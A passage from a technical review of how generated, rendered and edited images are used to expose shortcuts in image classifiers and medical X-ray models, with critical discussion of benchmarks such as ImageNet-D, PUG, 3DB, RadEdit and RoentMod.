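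CNS-Bench also restores the matched comparison. Dünkel and colleagues started from invented words like those in ImageNet*, then trained a small add-on to the diffusion model for each class and each change. Increasing the strength of a snow add-on, for example, produces the same scene at six levels of snow. They reused the starting noise and left the add-on off for the first quarter of the denoising, so the layout mostly stays the same.

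The set has 192,168 images covering 100 classes and 14 kinds of change. In a user study, about 1% of the images showed the wrong class. The ranking of more than 40 classifiers depended on both the kind of change and its strength. With painting styles, a standard vision transformer outperformed competing models at mild levels but did worse than them at strong ones.

With cartoon styles, many classifiers failed abruptly at one level. Dünkel and colleagues suggest the classifiers may have started answering "comic book", an ImageNet class. That answer would arguably be correct, as with LANCE's schnauzers.

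### Keeping only the images that models get wrong

Zhang and colleagues used Stable Diffusion to combine 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. The prompts were simple phrases such as "a backpack in the wheat field", "a knitted backpack" and "a backpack made of leather". One version of CLIP recognised 94% to 96% of the objects, compared with 75% on real ImageNet photographs, so the images were too easy to be much of a test.

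*When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports on classifiers trained on images from a single generator. A classifier trained on images from the Qwen generator scored 97.9% on new Qwen images but 9.9% on real photographs. With the much older Stable Diffusion 1.5, the figures were 79.6% and 45.5%. Generated classes seem to be easier to tell apart than real ones, and newer generators have not fixed this.

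To make the test harder, Zhang and colleagues kept only images that three versions of CLIP and a ResNet-50 all misclassified. People then checked these images, and 4,835 remained. Accuracy on them was 12.6% for a ResNet-101 and 9.3% for a large vision transformer, about 55 and 59 percentage points below their ImageNet scores.

These figures do not show how often the models fail on unusual backgrounds or materials. They estimate

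P(the tested model is right | all four selecting models are wrong),

which can be very low even if the model is right on nearly every image in the original pool. The version of CLIP that recognised 94% to 96% of the pool was one of the four selecting models, so its score on ImageNet-D is zero by construction. A model that resembles the selecting models will also tend to do worse than an equally accurate model that makes different mistakes.

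Zhang and colleagues ran a useful comparison by selecting real ImageNet photographs in the same way.

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | ImageNet photographs selected by failure | ImageNet-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 67.95% | 11.09% | 21.90% |
| LLaVA | 79.32% | 41.43% | 49.65% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.77% | 65.22% | 71.96% |

They take this as evidence that generated images are about as good as real ones at exposing failures that models share. But it also means selection alone can produce a drop this large, without unusual backgrounds or materials.

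LLaVA and MiniGPT-4, which answer in words, had an easier task than the classifiers. They chose between the right answer and the wrong answer that CLIP ranked highest, so guessing would score 50%. LLaVA scored at about that level on ImageNet-D. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier.

Selecting images that models fail on also raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 generated images show the wrong object, and that the four models all "fail" on 90% of those but on only 3% of the rest. The selected set then has 900 wrong images and 2,970 correct ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 1% to 23%.

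This is why the human check matters so much. Graduate students went through the images first, and 679 crowd workers then judged a sample. The workers accepted an image if they could recognise the named object or if the thing shown could be used as one. Their agreement was 91.09%, so perhaps one label in eleven is open to doubt. (The selected ImageNet photographs may have more wrong labels than usual too, which could be part of the reason they were harder.)

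ImageNet-D is more useful as a source of suspected shortcuts. CLIP classified a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket, and a bench in a swimming pool as swimming trunks. A tester would still need an image of the same plunger against a different background to confirm that the background caused the error.

### Matched sets of people

*SocialCounterfactuals* (Howard, Madasu and colleagues, 2023) tests whether models that match pictures to text associate occupations with people of a particular race, gender or physical type (skinny, obese, young, old or tattooed). Its matched images are generated without a starting photograph, from captions such as "A photo of an Asian female doctor". Each set keeps the occupation and the rest of the wording fixed and covers every combination of two attributes, so six races and two genders give 12 images.

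To keep the images in a set alike in other respects, Howard and colleagues generated them together, with shared attention maps. This method extends prompt-to-prompt editing, which LANCE also uses. The right amount of sharing varies from edit to edit, so they generated every set 100 times, sharing the maps for a random fraction (10% to 90%) of the denoising steps each time, and used filters to select the best.

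With 260 occupations, this produced 5,408,000 images, which then went through three filters. The first required a minimum CLIP similarity between each image and its caption and between the images in a set. The second removed sexual and similar content. The third checked whether CLIP could identify the intended attributes. For race and gender, CLIP had to get the gender right in all 12 images in a set and the race right in at least nine. The filters left 170,832 images in 13,824 sets (4.4% of the sets), covering 158 occupations.

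In a sample from the race and gender sets, 90.8% of the images matched their captions before the last filter and 97.5% after it. The errors before filtering were uneven, with the generator failing to draw a woman for 12% of the captions about Middle Eastern women but never failing to draw a Middle Eastern man. Some sets also differ in more than the intended attributes. For example, "football player" produced American football for White, Black and Latino people and soccer for the other groups.

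For the test itself, a model receives a neutral caption such as "a construction worker" and retrieves the 12 best matches from all the images for that occupation. Every group appears equally often and in nearly the same scenes, so none should gain an advantage from the scenery. The score is

MaxSkew = the largest value, over all groups, of ln(share of the retrieved images ÷ expected share).

If four of the 12 images show Asian men, when a proportionate number would be one, that group's skew is ln 4, or about 1.39. On a fifth of the occupations, MaxSkew for race and gender averaged 1.40 for the model ALIP, 1.02 for CLIP and 0.98 for FLAVA. Howard and colleagues conclude that all six models they tested are significantly skewed.

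But a model with no preference would have an average MaxSkew of about 1.02, not zero, because twelve images drawn at random from 12 equally common groups usually include two or three from the same group. The averages for CLIP and FLAVA therefore don't show a preference by themselves, while ALIP's is well above that level. The baseline would be lower for a model that tends to retrieve whole sets together, since each set contains every group once. Results for single occupations can be more informative. For "doctor", OpenCLIP strongly favoured images of Asian men, and three other models favoured Indian men.

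### Do generated tests rank models as real ones do?

A test that is too hard or too easy can still help someone choose between models if it ranks them correctly. In a small but encouraging comparison, *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated* (2026) tested models on 50 synthetic street scenes and 50 photographs. The models agreed with human labels less often on the synthetic scenes, but their ranking was the same.

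Zhi, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?*, report one good result and one bad one with generated drone images. In the first test, four systems looked for debris on roads in 76 real images and 200 generated ones. The generator worked from real drone frames and written instructions, rather than from text alone. All four systems scored lower on the generated images, but their ranking was the same. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first, with an F1 score of 0.742 on the real images and 0.667 on the generated ones, and only its lead over the others was statistically clear.

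The second test ran four vehicle and pedestrian detectors on 446 images from a different generator. Faster R-CNN came first on real photographs and last on the generated images. Scores on the real photographs ranged only from 18.25 to 20.45 out of 100, so some reordering would not be surprising. But on the generated images Faster R-CNN scored almost 13 points below the best detector, RF-DETR, a much larger gap than any on the real photographs. The two collections also showed different scenes, so the generator may not be the only cause of the gap.

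The largest comparison involves face recognition and uses generators built for faces rather than general text-to-image models. In *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces*, Borsukiewicz, Lunghi and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models on 12 synthetic collections and seven real ones. They used rank correlation to measure how closely the model rankings on synthetic and real collections agreed, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. Averaged over four error measures, the correlation was 0.87 for the two best collections, MorphFace and Vec2Face. It was lowest for SynMulti-PIE (0.03) and ControlFace10k (−0.52), which their makers had designed specifically for evaluation.

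Image collections that looked more like real photographs did not always produce better rankings. By a standard statistical measure, the CemiFace collection was closer to the real faces than either of the two collections that produced the best rankings, but its rank correlation was only 0.65.

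## What do rendering engines control that image generators cannot?

Unusual pictures are hard to get from an image generator. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* used instructions such as giving an animal an exact number of legs, but only 110 of the 302 pictures generated for its counting task were usable. A rendering engine draws what the scene file specifies, however unusual, so you can make a five-legged horse by adding a leg to the file.

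Each object in a scene is a mesh, a surface made of small triangles with an image of its material wrapped around it. *Strike (with) a Pose* (Alcorn, Li and colleagues, 2018) writes the rendered image as R(w; φ), where w is the object's pose, given by three numbers for position and three for rotation, and φ is everything else: shape, surface, background, camera and lights. Changing one number in w and rendering again gives a counterfactual pair. The correct label is known for both images because they show the same object.

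Rendering engines can have very specific lighting settings. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025), a test for robot-control models, separately varies the light's colour, its direction and the strength of highlights, and can turn shadows off.

A label can be correct even when the image doesn't contain enough information to determine it. *SpaRRTa* (2026), which tests spatial relations between objects, marks positions within 15 degrees of a diagonal as ambiguous because "left" and "in front" are both defensible. *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) uses a separate program to look for objects whose answers can't be determined from the available views.

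### Three million pictures of a school bus

Alcorn and colleagues bought about a hundred 3D models and kept the 30 most realistic, mostly vehicles and street objects. They used these to test Inception-v3, an image classifier. The classifier correctly labeled 77.45% of ImageNet photographs and 83.23% of renders showing the 30 objects in ordinary upright views.

They then placed each object at random positions within the camera's view, turned to random angles, against a plain grey background. They made three million pictures of each object, one million at each of three light levels. Inception-v3 classified 3.09% of the pictures correctly for the median object. The figure was 3.48% for the school bus, 0.29% for the jeep and 49.88% for the umbrella. It was 95% or 96% for three soccer balls, which look much the same from every side.

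The 3.09% is a share of all possible poses, most of which rarely occur on a road. An upside-down bus far from the camera counts as much as one seen from the front. Alcorn and colleagues therefore also ran a test closer to the one-attribute comparisons in earlier sections. For each object, they took 100 correctly classified poses and redrew one of the six numbers 100 times while holding the other five fixed.

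| What changed | Typical share of pictures misclassified | Typical smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2.0 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Distance from the camera | 81% | 5.4% change in apparent size |
| Yaw (turning left or right) | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch (tipping forwards or back) | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll (tipping sideways) | 81% | 9.17° |

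Some of these starting poses were probably already close to being misclassified, since Alcorn and colleagues drew them at random from all the poses the classifier got right. A bus seen squarely from the front might still be classified correctly after a larger turn.

Retraining AlexNet, an older network, on misclassified poses cut its error rate on the 30 training objects from 99.67% to 6.7%, but its error rate on seven other objects from the same classes was still 89.2%. Alcorn and colleagues suspect that the network may have used the grey background to tell renders from ImageNet photographs, a shortcut that their own images would have introduced.

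Some later models handle unusual poses much better. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 51 objects upright and rotated, and offered two labels for each picture, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. On the rotated objects, people with unlimited time were right 98.9% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Flash 97.7%, and the best of five image-only networks 70.1%. About half of the rotated pictures were ones that another network had misclassified, which may have lowered the image-only networks' scores. On the other half, the best image-only network scored 82%. The GPT-4 and Claude models they tested also did much worse on rotated objects than on upright ones.

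### Coffee in the mug

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a general tool for such tests. The user supplies 3D objects, backgrounds and a list of *controls*, such as rotation, zoom or surface texture. The software combines the controls, renders the scenes in the 3D program Blender, and records how the classifier responds. Leclerc and colleagues used the tool to test a ResNet-18, which had 69.8% accuracy on ImageNet, on objects from 16 ImageNet classes.

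In one experiment, researchers mapped how accurately a classifier recognized a coffee mug depending on which part of its surface was visible. Accuracy fell when the inside was showing. Mugs in ImageNet usually have coffee in them, so the researchers wrote a rendering control that fills the mug with any mixture of water, milk and coffee, and rendered the mug from angles that show the inside.

The classifier gave the same answer for every liquid at only 20.7% of the viewpoints. It was most likely to answer "coffee mug" when the mug held coffee. More water moved its answers towards "bucket", and more milk towards "cup" or "pill bottle". One researcher went from the idea to this result in less than a day.

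The 20.7% may overstate how much the classifier usually depends on coffee, because this mug was already difficult to recognise. Even in an easy pose on a white background, the classifier recognised it only 13.4% of the time, and a classifier that gives several labels similar scores switches between them easily. The direction of the change is better evidence of a shortcut, and it resembles Vendrow and colleagues' finding about plates and food.

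Background effects can easily mislead. When Leclerc and colleagues rendered the same mug in 408 settings, the classifier was most accurate against skies, fields and mountains and least accurate indoors and in cities. If it had relied on familiar surroundings, the reverse would be more likely. They counted edges in the backgrounds and found that accuracy fell as the scenes became busier, so clutter is the more plausible explanation.

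Covering objects with animal skins reduced accuracy by 90% to 95% on pictures the classifier had previously got right. Its new predictions usually matched the skin rather than the shape.

### Could the grass be eating the horse?

*PUG* (2023), from Meta, is a family of image datasets made with Unreal Engine, a video-game engine. One part tests CLIP and similar models. An earlier benchmark, ARO, required models to choose between captions like "the horse eating the grass" and "the grass eating the horse". A model can choose correctly without the picture because only one caption is plausible.

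Meta's researchers avoided this shortcut by rendering scenes in which both captions make sense, such as an elephant on the left and a camel on the right, or the reverse. They used 32 animals and 10 backgrounds. When a picture showed one animal and the captions differed only in "left" or "right", ten models chose the correct caption 46.7% to 52.0% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. With two animals, the range was 53.2% to 56.2%. Most models could identify the background, so they got some information from the renders.

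The researchers then fine-tuned a CLIP model on a separate set of rendered pictures with captions about positions and attributes. Its average score on ARO rose from 57.3% to 65.4%, but its score on left and right for a single animal rose only from 49.8% to 50.8%. The higher ARO score was poor evidence that the model had learned to tell left from right.

(The collection has a coincidence of its own. In pictures comparing a blue animal with a red one, the blue animal is always on the left. The engine could have drawn both arrangements, but nobody asked it to.)

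These models date from 2023 or earlier, but three-dimensional tests are still hard for current ones. On one task in *MultiView-Bench* (2026), every model scored below 34% accuracy with a single view of the scene. With six views, the eight newer models improved by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

### What changing one thing at a time misses

Two attributes *interact* when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Leclerc and colleagues found an example with an orange, where the classifier was generally accurate at twofold zoom but failed at that zoom in one well-lit mountain scene.

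Suppose, with invented numbers, that accuracy is 80% for an orange at normal zoom in a studio. Zooming in raises it to 90%, and moving the orange to the mountains lowers it to 75%. Someone who tested each change separately would expect about 85% for both together. If the real figure is 10%, the interaction is

f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0) = 10 − 90 − 75 + 80 = −75 points,

where the first number in each bracket is 1 for the closer view and the second is 1 for the mountains. Only the picture with both changes reveals the failure.

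A full grid contains every combination, but it grows very quickly. PUG's set for testing ImageNet classifiers has 724 objects and changes one attribute at a time. It uses 64 backgrounds, 9 textures, 7 colours of light, and 6 values for each of seven other attributes (size, three camera angles and three object angles). This comes to

64 + 9 + 7 + (7 × 6) = 122 pictures per object,

or 88,328 in all. A full grid of the same values would need

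64 × 9 × 7 × 6⁷ = 1,128,701,952 pictures per object.

Meta's setup took about a second per picture and ran on 64 GPUs at once. At that speed, the full grid would take about 204 days for one object and 400 years for all 724.

Varying the attributes in pairs is a practical compromise. The ten attributes form 45 pairs, and rendering every combination of values for each pair would give 5,203 pictures per object. The whole set would take about 16 hours to render. This would catch a failure like the orange's, but could miss one that occurs only when three attributes take particular values. A full grid is also possible if it's small enough. Another PUG collection covers every combination of 70 animals, 64 backgrounds, 3 sizes, 4 textures and 4 camera angles, and its 215,040 pictures took about an hour to render.

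Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues (2022) combined these approaches in *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation*. They varied five attributes singly and in pairs, then drew 1,000 random combinations per object from a grid of 146,410. A sample this size estimates average accuracy well, but it includes any particular pair of values only about eight or nine times.

Results also depend on the settings held fixed while one attribute changes. In PUG, changing the light gave the lowest accuracy of any attribute, between 3.3% and 19.1% for eleven classifiers. Ibrahim and colleagues first fine-tuned their classifiers on renders of objects in standard settings, and found that the colour of the light mattered least. It lowered accuracy by 3.2 points on average, compared with 50.0 for pose. PUG didn't train its classifiers on the renders, and it used strong colours such as pure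 red and blue. It also set the lighting images in an opera house, but most of its other images on a bare salt flat. Its low scores could therefore come from the light, the opera house or the two together, and the published averages don't separate these effects.

### How far is a render from a photograph?

The main objection to testing with rendered images is that a classifier may respond to the rendering instead of the attribute being tested. *Automating 3D Dataset Generation with Neural Radiance Fields* (2025) distinguishes an *appearance gap*, where rendered surfaces and light look wrong, from a *content gap*, where the scenes lack the variety of the real world.

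Alcorn and colleagues checked the appearance gap by comparing 56 pairs of renders and photographs, each showing the same kind of object in the same pose. Inception-v3's top predictions agreed for 71.43% of the pairs. They also rendered 150 photographs that the classifier got wrong. Where the photograph looked unusual, the classifier got 98.3% of the renders wrong too, but this is weak evidence of agreement because it nearly always fails on renders in random poses. Where the photograph looked ordinary, it got about 45% of the renders right, so those renders were easier to classify than the photographs.

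Leclerc and colleagues made a better comparison by building a 3D copy of a real studio and using 3D models of real objects. For each object, they chose five rendered scenes that the classifier got right and five that it got wrong. They then recreated the scenes in the studio and photographed them, using a phone app that overlaid the render on the camera's view to help align everything.

The classifier was right on both the render and the photograph, or wrong on both, 85% of the time. Half the renders were failures, so agreement would have been about 50% if results on the renders were unrelated to results on the photographs. Agreement was lower for metal objects such as the hammer and the drill than for simple ones like the bowl. The overall agreement is strong evidence that rendered failures often carry over to real objects, at least for changes of pose and position in one carefully copied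 room. It doesn't cover the liquids in the mug, which would need their own photographs.

The content gap is harder to address with an experiment, because a tester can only render what someone has modelled. The supply of 3D models has grown well beyond the 30 objects Alcorn and colleagues used. *Test-Time Canonicalization by Foundation Models for Robust Perception* (2025) draws on a collection of 46,207 objects in 1,156 categories, and the 2025 work on radiance fields automates making new models. But a copyright tag like the one on the horse photographs will appear in a rendered scene only if someone adds it.

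### Rendering first, realism second

Several recent systems try to narrow the appearance gap by passing a render through a diffusion model. *RealMaster* (2026) does this for video, aiming to preserve the scene's structure and movement. *Dreamland* (2025) keeps the layout of a simulated driving scene and changes the weather, place or light to match a text prompt. *RoboRender* (2026) gives a video model only the simulator's depth information (the distance to each surface), while the simulator still supplies the geometry and labels.

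The second stage is an image generator, though, so off-target changes and entanglement can return. In *AnyGameRenderer* (2026), a video model, before extra training, left some of the engine's placeholder shapes undrawn, added a creature that wasn't in the scene, and turned a view from above into a group portrait. In *Zero-shot Inexact CAD Model Alignment from a Single Image* (2025), Stable Diffusion had trouble with rarely photographed views, such as the back of a cabinet, and some of its pictures showed the object from the wrong angle. The researchers filtered out bad pictures, which is sensible for training data, but in a test of unusual poses the same filter could remove the cases that matter most.

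The newest systems follow the engine more closely. *DemoFoundry* (2026), which makes training videos for robots, raised its event alignment score from 80.95% to 95.23% by using its own version of an existing video generator. Newer generators aren't always better for this step. *A Hybrid Approach for Closing the Sim2real Appearance Gap* (2026) found that REGEN, a more traditional image-translation model, made game-engine pictures more realistic than the diffusion editor FLUX.2-4B Klein did, and that using both worked best. Testers using any of these systems can also run the classifier on the plain renders, since a failure that appears there too can't have come from the second stage.

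## What have edited chest X-rays shown?

Images in hospital archives often show a disease together with its treatment. A *pneumothorax*, or collapsed lung, is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often treat it by inserting a tube, called a chest drain, to let the air out. In CANDID-PTX, a collection of chest X-rays, only 1% of the images show a drain without a pneumothorax. A classifier trained on these images can do well by detecting the drain, but then doctors can't use it to check whether the treatment has worked.

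An image generator trained on such archives can learn the same association. Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues found in *RadEdit* (2024) that an editor given only a text instruction to remove the pneumothorax may remove the drain too. When they used LANCE's editing method to remove signs of COVID-19, it also changed the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Edits like these change the disease and the suspected shortcut together, so they can't show which one the classifier uses.

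### Marking what to change and what to keep

RadEdit adds two *masks*, outlines laid over the image. The edit mask covers what should change, such as the pneumothorax, and the keep mask covers what must stay, such as the drain.

1. Add noise to the X-ray in steps, recording the version at each noise level.
2. Starting from the noisiest version, have a diffusion model predict the noise with a prompt such as "No acute cardiopulmonary process" (radiologists' usual phrase for a normal X-ray). Exaggerate the prompt's effect as LANCE does, but only inside the edit mask:

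   ε̂ = ε_empty + m_edit · w(ε_prompt − ε_empty),

   where m_edit is 1 inside the edit mask and 0 outside it, and w is 15.
3. Use this prediction to move to the next lower noise level. Inside the keep mask, put back the recorded version for that level.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no noise is left.

The prompt has no direct influence outside the edit mask. Areas outside both masks can still change a little, which lets the model blend the edit into its surroundings.

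### Hospital marks, chest drains and hidden lungs

Pérez-García and colleagues used RadEdit to test two pairs of classifiers. They expected the first classifier in each pair to rely on a shortcut more than the second would.

For COVID-19, the first classifier learned from positive X-rays in the BIMCV collection and negative ones in MIMIC-CXR, a Boston hospital's archive, so it could succeed by recognising the source. The second learned from positive and negative X-rays, both from BIMCV. The edits removed the signs of COVID-19 from BIMCV images but kept the side markers and other marks of their origin.

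For pneumothorax, the first classifier was trained on CANDID-PTX. The second was trained on a different dataset to outline the pneumothorax as well as detect it. The edits removed the pneumothorax and kept the drain.

| Task | Classifier | Accuracy on real test images | Accuracy on edited images |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | First | 99.1% | 5.5% |
| COVID-19 | Second | 74.4% | 76.0% |
| Pneumothorax | First | 93.3% | 17.9% |
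| Pneumothorax | Second | 93.7% | 81.7% |

The first COVID-19 classifier still labeled 94.5% of the 2,774 edited images as positive. If the editing had left obvious signs of disease, the second classifier should have labeled many of them positive too. But the second classifiers' scores are weaker evidence that the editing worked than they seem, because the edited images are all negative cases, and a classifier that rarely predicts disease would also score well on them.

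Editing was useful in the pneumothorax test because the real test set had only 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, so a single mistake would change the accuracy by about 6 percentage points. RadEdit produced 628 such images. The second classifier's accuracy fell by 12 points on these, which Pérez-García and colleagues attribute to some remaining dependence on drains, though imperfect edits could also have contributed.

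The third test was of models that outline the lungs. Pérez-García and colleagues added abnormalities to healthy X-rays without moving the edges of the lungs, so the original outlines should still have been correct. They scored the models with the Dice coefficient, which for a predicted region A and a correct region B is

2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|),

here multiplied by 100, so that 100 means a perfect match.

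| X-rays | Model trained on mostly healthy patients | Model trained on more varied patients |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 97.4 | 95.5 |
| Added oedema (fluid in the lungs) | 93.8 | 93.9 |
| Added consolidation (solid-looking lung tissue) | 85.9 | 88.1 |
| Added pacemaker | 85.0 | 87.3 |

This result is less clear than the other two. Adding a pacemaker lowered the first model's score by 12.4 points and the second model's by 8.2. The drop shared by both models could have occurred because lungs behind a pacemaker are hard to outline, or because the edit moved the lung's edge and made the original outline wrong. Only the remaining drop of about 4 points suggests an effect of the first model's narrower training.

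### How far can a mask be trusted?

To measure the effect of masks, Pérez-García and colleagues added oedema to X-rays with RadEdit, which uses masks, and with LANCE's method, which does not. They then ran the more broadly trained model on the edited images. Its Dice score was 93.9 with RadEdit and 80.1 with LANCE's method, even when both inverted the image in the same way. Without masks, the editor had apparently changed the shape or position of the lungs.

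Masks still let some unwanted changes through. In a blinded comparison by Afaq and Raza (2026), in *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing*, two readers found unintended changes in 7.1% of 240 RadEdit edits. The rate was 1.7% for a new editor that learns where to edit and then builds the final image as

(1 − A) · original + A · edited version,

where A is 1 well inside the mask and 0 outside it. A separately trained version that relied on this last step alone had a rate of 2.1%, so much of the improvement may come simply from putting the original pixels back. The full editor also kept the medical devices in 476 of 480 X-rays that had them.

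Copying pixels guarantees that nothing changes outside the mask, but Afaq and Raza point out that it doesn't show the mask is in the right place. *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026) also confines edits to a region in order to exclude unrelated correlations. In Afaq and Raza's main test of 2,400 edits, that paper's model made unintended changes 8.0% of the time, compared with 7.0% for RadEdit and 0.8% for their own editor.

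A keep mask also protects only the regions someone thought to outline. Because an X-ray flattens the chest into two dimensions, a drain that crosses a pneumothorax shares pixels with it, so no outline can fully separate them.

In *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models*, Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) note that masks can't handle changes to age or to the direction from which the X-ray was taken, because these affect the whole image. They built an editor that takes such attributes as direct inputs and needs no mask. To test it, they trained ten classifiers to detect pleural effusion (fluid around the lung), varying how strongly the X-ray's direction correlated with the disease in the training data. Editing the direction changed 11% of predictions when there was no correlation and 47% when the correlation was strongest. The classifiers' AUC on real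 images stayed between 0.72 and 0.84, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference.

### Adding and removing pacemakers

In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2024) used FastDiME, one of the guided diffusion methods in Bender and colleagues' comparisons, to add and remove pacemakers and chest drains. At each step, FastDiME masks the places where its estimate of the finished picture differs most from the original, then restores everything outside the mask. A separate classifier that detects the device guided the edits, so the disease classifier under test did not influence them.

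The researchers trained three classifiers to detect an enlarged heart. In the first classifier's training data, every diseased patient had a pacemaker and no healthy patient did. In the second's, 75% of diseased patients and 25% of healthy patients had one. In the third's, half of each group did, so the pacemaker was no help in predicting disease. They did the same for pneumothorax and chest drains. The first classifier in each set is a positive control. The table gives the average change in the predicted probability of disease.

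| Diseased training patients with the device | Pacemaker removed | Pacemaker added | Drain removed | Drain added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.40 | +0.26 | −0.04 | +0.22 |
| 75% | −0.14 | +0.03 | −0.01 | +0.10 |
| 50% | +0.01 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.02 |

The test responded to the planted shortcuts, and the average changes for the balanced classifiers are close to zero, as they should be. But the pacemaker edits still shifted the balanced classifier's individual predictions by 0.12 on average, regardless of direction, compared with 0.15 for the 75% classifier and 0.36 for the 100% one. A tester who looked only at the size of the changes could easily have mistaken that 0.12 for a weak shortcut.

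The drain results show why it helps to add drains as well as remove them, since a tester who had only removed them would nearly have missed the shortcut. The 100% classifier depended heavily on drains, as its AUC fell from 0.98 to 0.65 on a test set where drains no longer predicted disease. Yet removing the drain hardly changed its predictions, perhaps because the edits left parts of the tube behind or because the classifier had also learned other signs that accompany a drain.

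Weng and colleagues warn that their generator might change signs of the disease along with the device. To reduce this risk, they trained the device detector only on diseased patients, so that it could not learn to use the disease as a sign of a pacemaker. Because they built these biased classifiers on purpose, the experiment shows that the test can find such a shortcut, but it doesn't measure how common the shortcut is in medical systems.

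### One new finding in a normal X-ray

RadEdit and FastDiME tested devices and marks as suspected shortcuts. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model that reports several diseases uses one as a shortcut for another. Sick patients often have more than one problem, so a model could learn that any abnormality makes every disease more likely.

RoentMod edits real chest X-rays using a text prompt such as "left upper lobe mass". It combines two existing systems without further training. The first is RoentGen, a version of Stable Diffusion further trained on MIMIC-CXR to generate X-rays from text. The second is Stable Diffusion's standard editing tool, which adds noise to an image and then removes it. RoentMod uses no masks and takes less than two seconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

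Cooke and colleagues edited 100 normal X-rays with eight prompts each. A radiologist and a radiology resident each examined 400 of the edited images without knowing the prompts, and together they judged 745 of the 800 realistic. Six findings appeared in 89% to 99% of the images meant to show them: an enlarged heart, oedema, pleural effusion, pneumonia, hernia and a lung mass. Emphysema and lung nodules appeared in only 76% and 70%, so the researchers left both out of the later tests.

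According to the 2025 preprint, this study included no real X-rays for comparison, which could have made the results look too good. The published version adds a second study with equal numbers of real and edited images. Readers in that study judged 487 of the 504 edited images realistic.

Cooke and colleagues then ran four models on the original and edited X-rays: two from the TorchXRayVision library and two foundation models, ElixrB and Ark+. They converted each score to a percentile of that model's scores across a whole collection of X-rays, then measured the median change in percentile after each edit.

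In all four models, adding one finding raised the scores for others. ElixrB's scores for pneumonia and oedema rose by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ responded least overall, but adding a lung mass still raised its scores for all the other findings by 20 to 58 points.

Percentiles make scores comparable across models that use different scales, but they can also exaggerate small changes. If most X-rays in a collection get a hernia score close to zero, an increase from 0.1% to 0.3% could move an image past half of them without changing any diagnosis.

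### Did the models take a shortcut or read the picture correctly?

Cooke and colleagues conclude that all four models probably use one disease as a shortcut for others. But RoentMod often added abnormalities that the prompt didn't ask for. The readers saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the X-rays edited to show oedema, and in 35% to 50% of those edited with each of the other prompts. They also saw oedema in 46% of the X-rays edited to show an enlarged heart. A model that reports one of these added abnormalities is correct, so its report isn't evidence of a shortcut.

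A higher score for an enlarged heart after an oedema edit is therefore almost no evidence of a shortcut. The two conditions also often occur together in real patients, because a failing heart commonly causes oedema. The extra enlarged hearts explain less of the response to the other prompts, because the published figures are medians. If 40 of 100 edited X-rays showed an enlarged heart and a model responded only to those, the median change would be zero. Adding a lung mass raised Ark+'s median score for an enlarged heart by at least 20 points, so the model probably responded to many images in which the readers saw a normal heart. Some of this rise could still come from hearts that grew slightly, but not enough for a reader to call them enlarged.

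Another problem is that Cooke and colleagues compared edited X-rays with real ones, so any trace that RoentMod leaves on every image counts towards the measured effect. The trace would cancel out between two edited versions of an image, as in DeGrave and colleagues' skin-cancer pairs. ElixrB and Ark+ both tended to report oedema whatever finding RoentMod had added. This is the weakest of the main findings, because a trace common to the edited images would produce the same result, and so would oedema that RoentMod added without being asked. The readers also agreed poorly about oedema, so it is hard to say how many of the images really showed it.

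The published paper includes two checks for stray changes. In the first, Cooke and colleagues report that pixel brightness changed only in the part of the chest where each finding belongs. But for most prompts, at least a third of the edits also enlarged the heart, so this check was probably too coarse to rule out subtle changes elsewhere. The second check used saliency maps, which suggested that one of the TorchXRayVision models was responding to the added finding when it raised its scores for other diseases. This supports Cooke and colleagues' explanation, although they cite evidence that such maps can look nearly the same after a model's weights are randomised. They also accept that the edits may contain changes that no human reader can see.

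Ark+'s response to lung masses is the best-supported result. All six edits came from the same generator, so a trace they all share can't explain why masses had a broader effect than the others. The changes in hernia scores after unrelated edits such as oedema are also hard to explain as correct readings, because most edited images contained no medically unrelated extra findings. These results make it likely that at least some of the models respond to one disease when scoring another, but they don't establish how strongly. The evidence is much weaker for pairs of findings that RoentMod often generated together.

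### Retraining on edited X-rays

Cooke and colleagues also used edited images to train a new model, combining 65,315 real X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with about 136,000 synthetic ones. According to the preprint, they accounted for RoentMod's extra findings by using the rates at which readers saw each finding as labels. For example, an X-ray edited to show oedema was labelled as 92% likely to show an enlarged heart.

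The table compares the new model's AUC with that of the TorchXRayVision model trained only on real NIH images. Neither model had trained on PadChest, a collection from a Spanish hospital.

| Finding | NIH, real images only | NIH, with synthetic images | PadChest, real images only | PadChest, with synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 0.907 | 0.950 | 0.890 | 0.907 |
| Oedema | 0.766 | 0.901 | 0.762 | 0.796 |
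| Pleural effusion | 0.862 | 0.909 | 0.832 | 0.847 |
| Pneumonia | 0.678 | 0.746 | 0.664 | 0.675 |
| Hernia | 0.820 | 0.922 | 0.784 | 0.898 |
| Lung mass | 0.810 | 0.854 | 0.841 | 0.833 |

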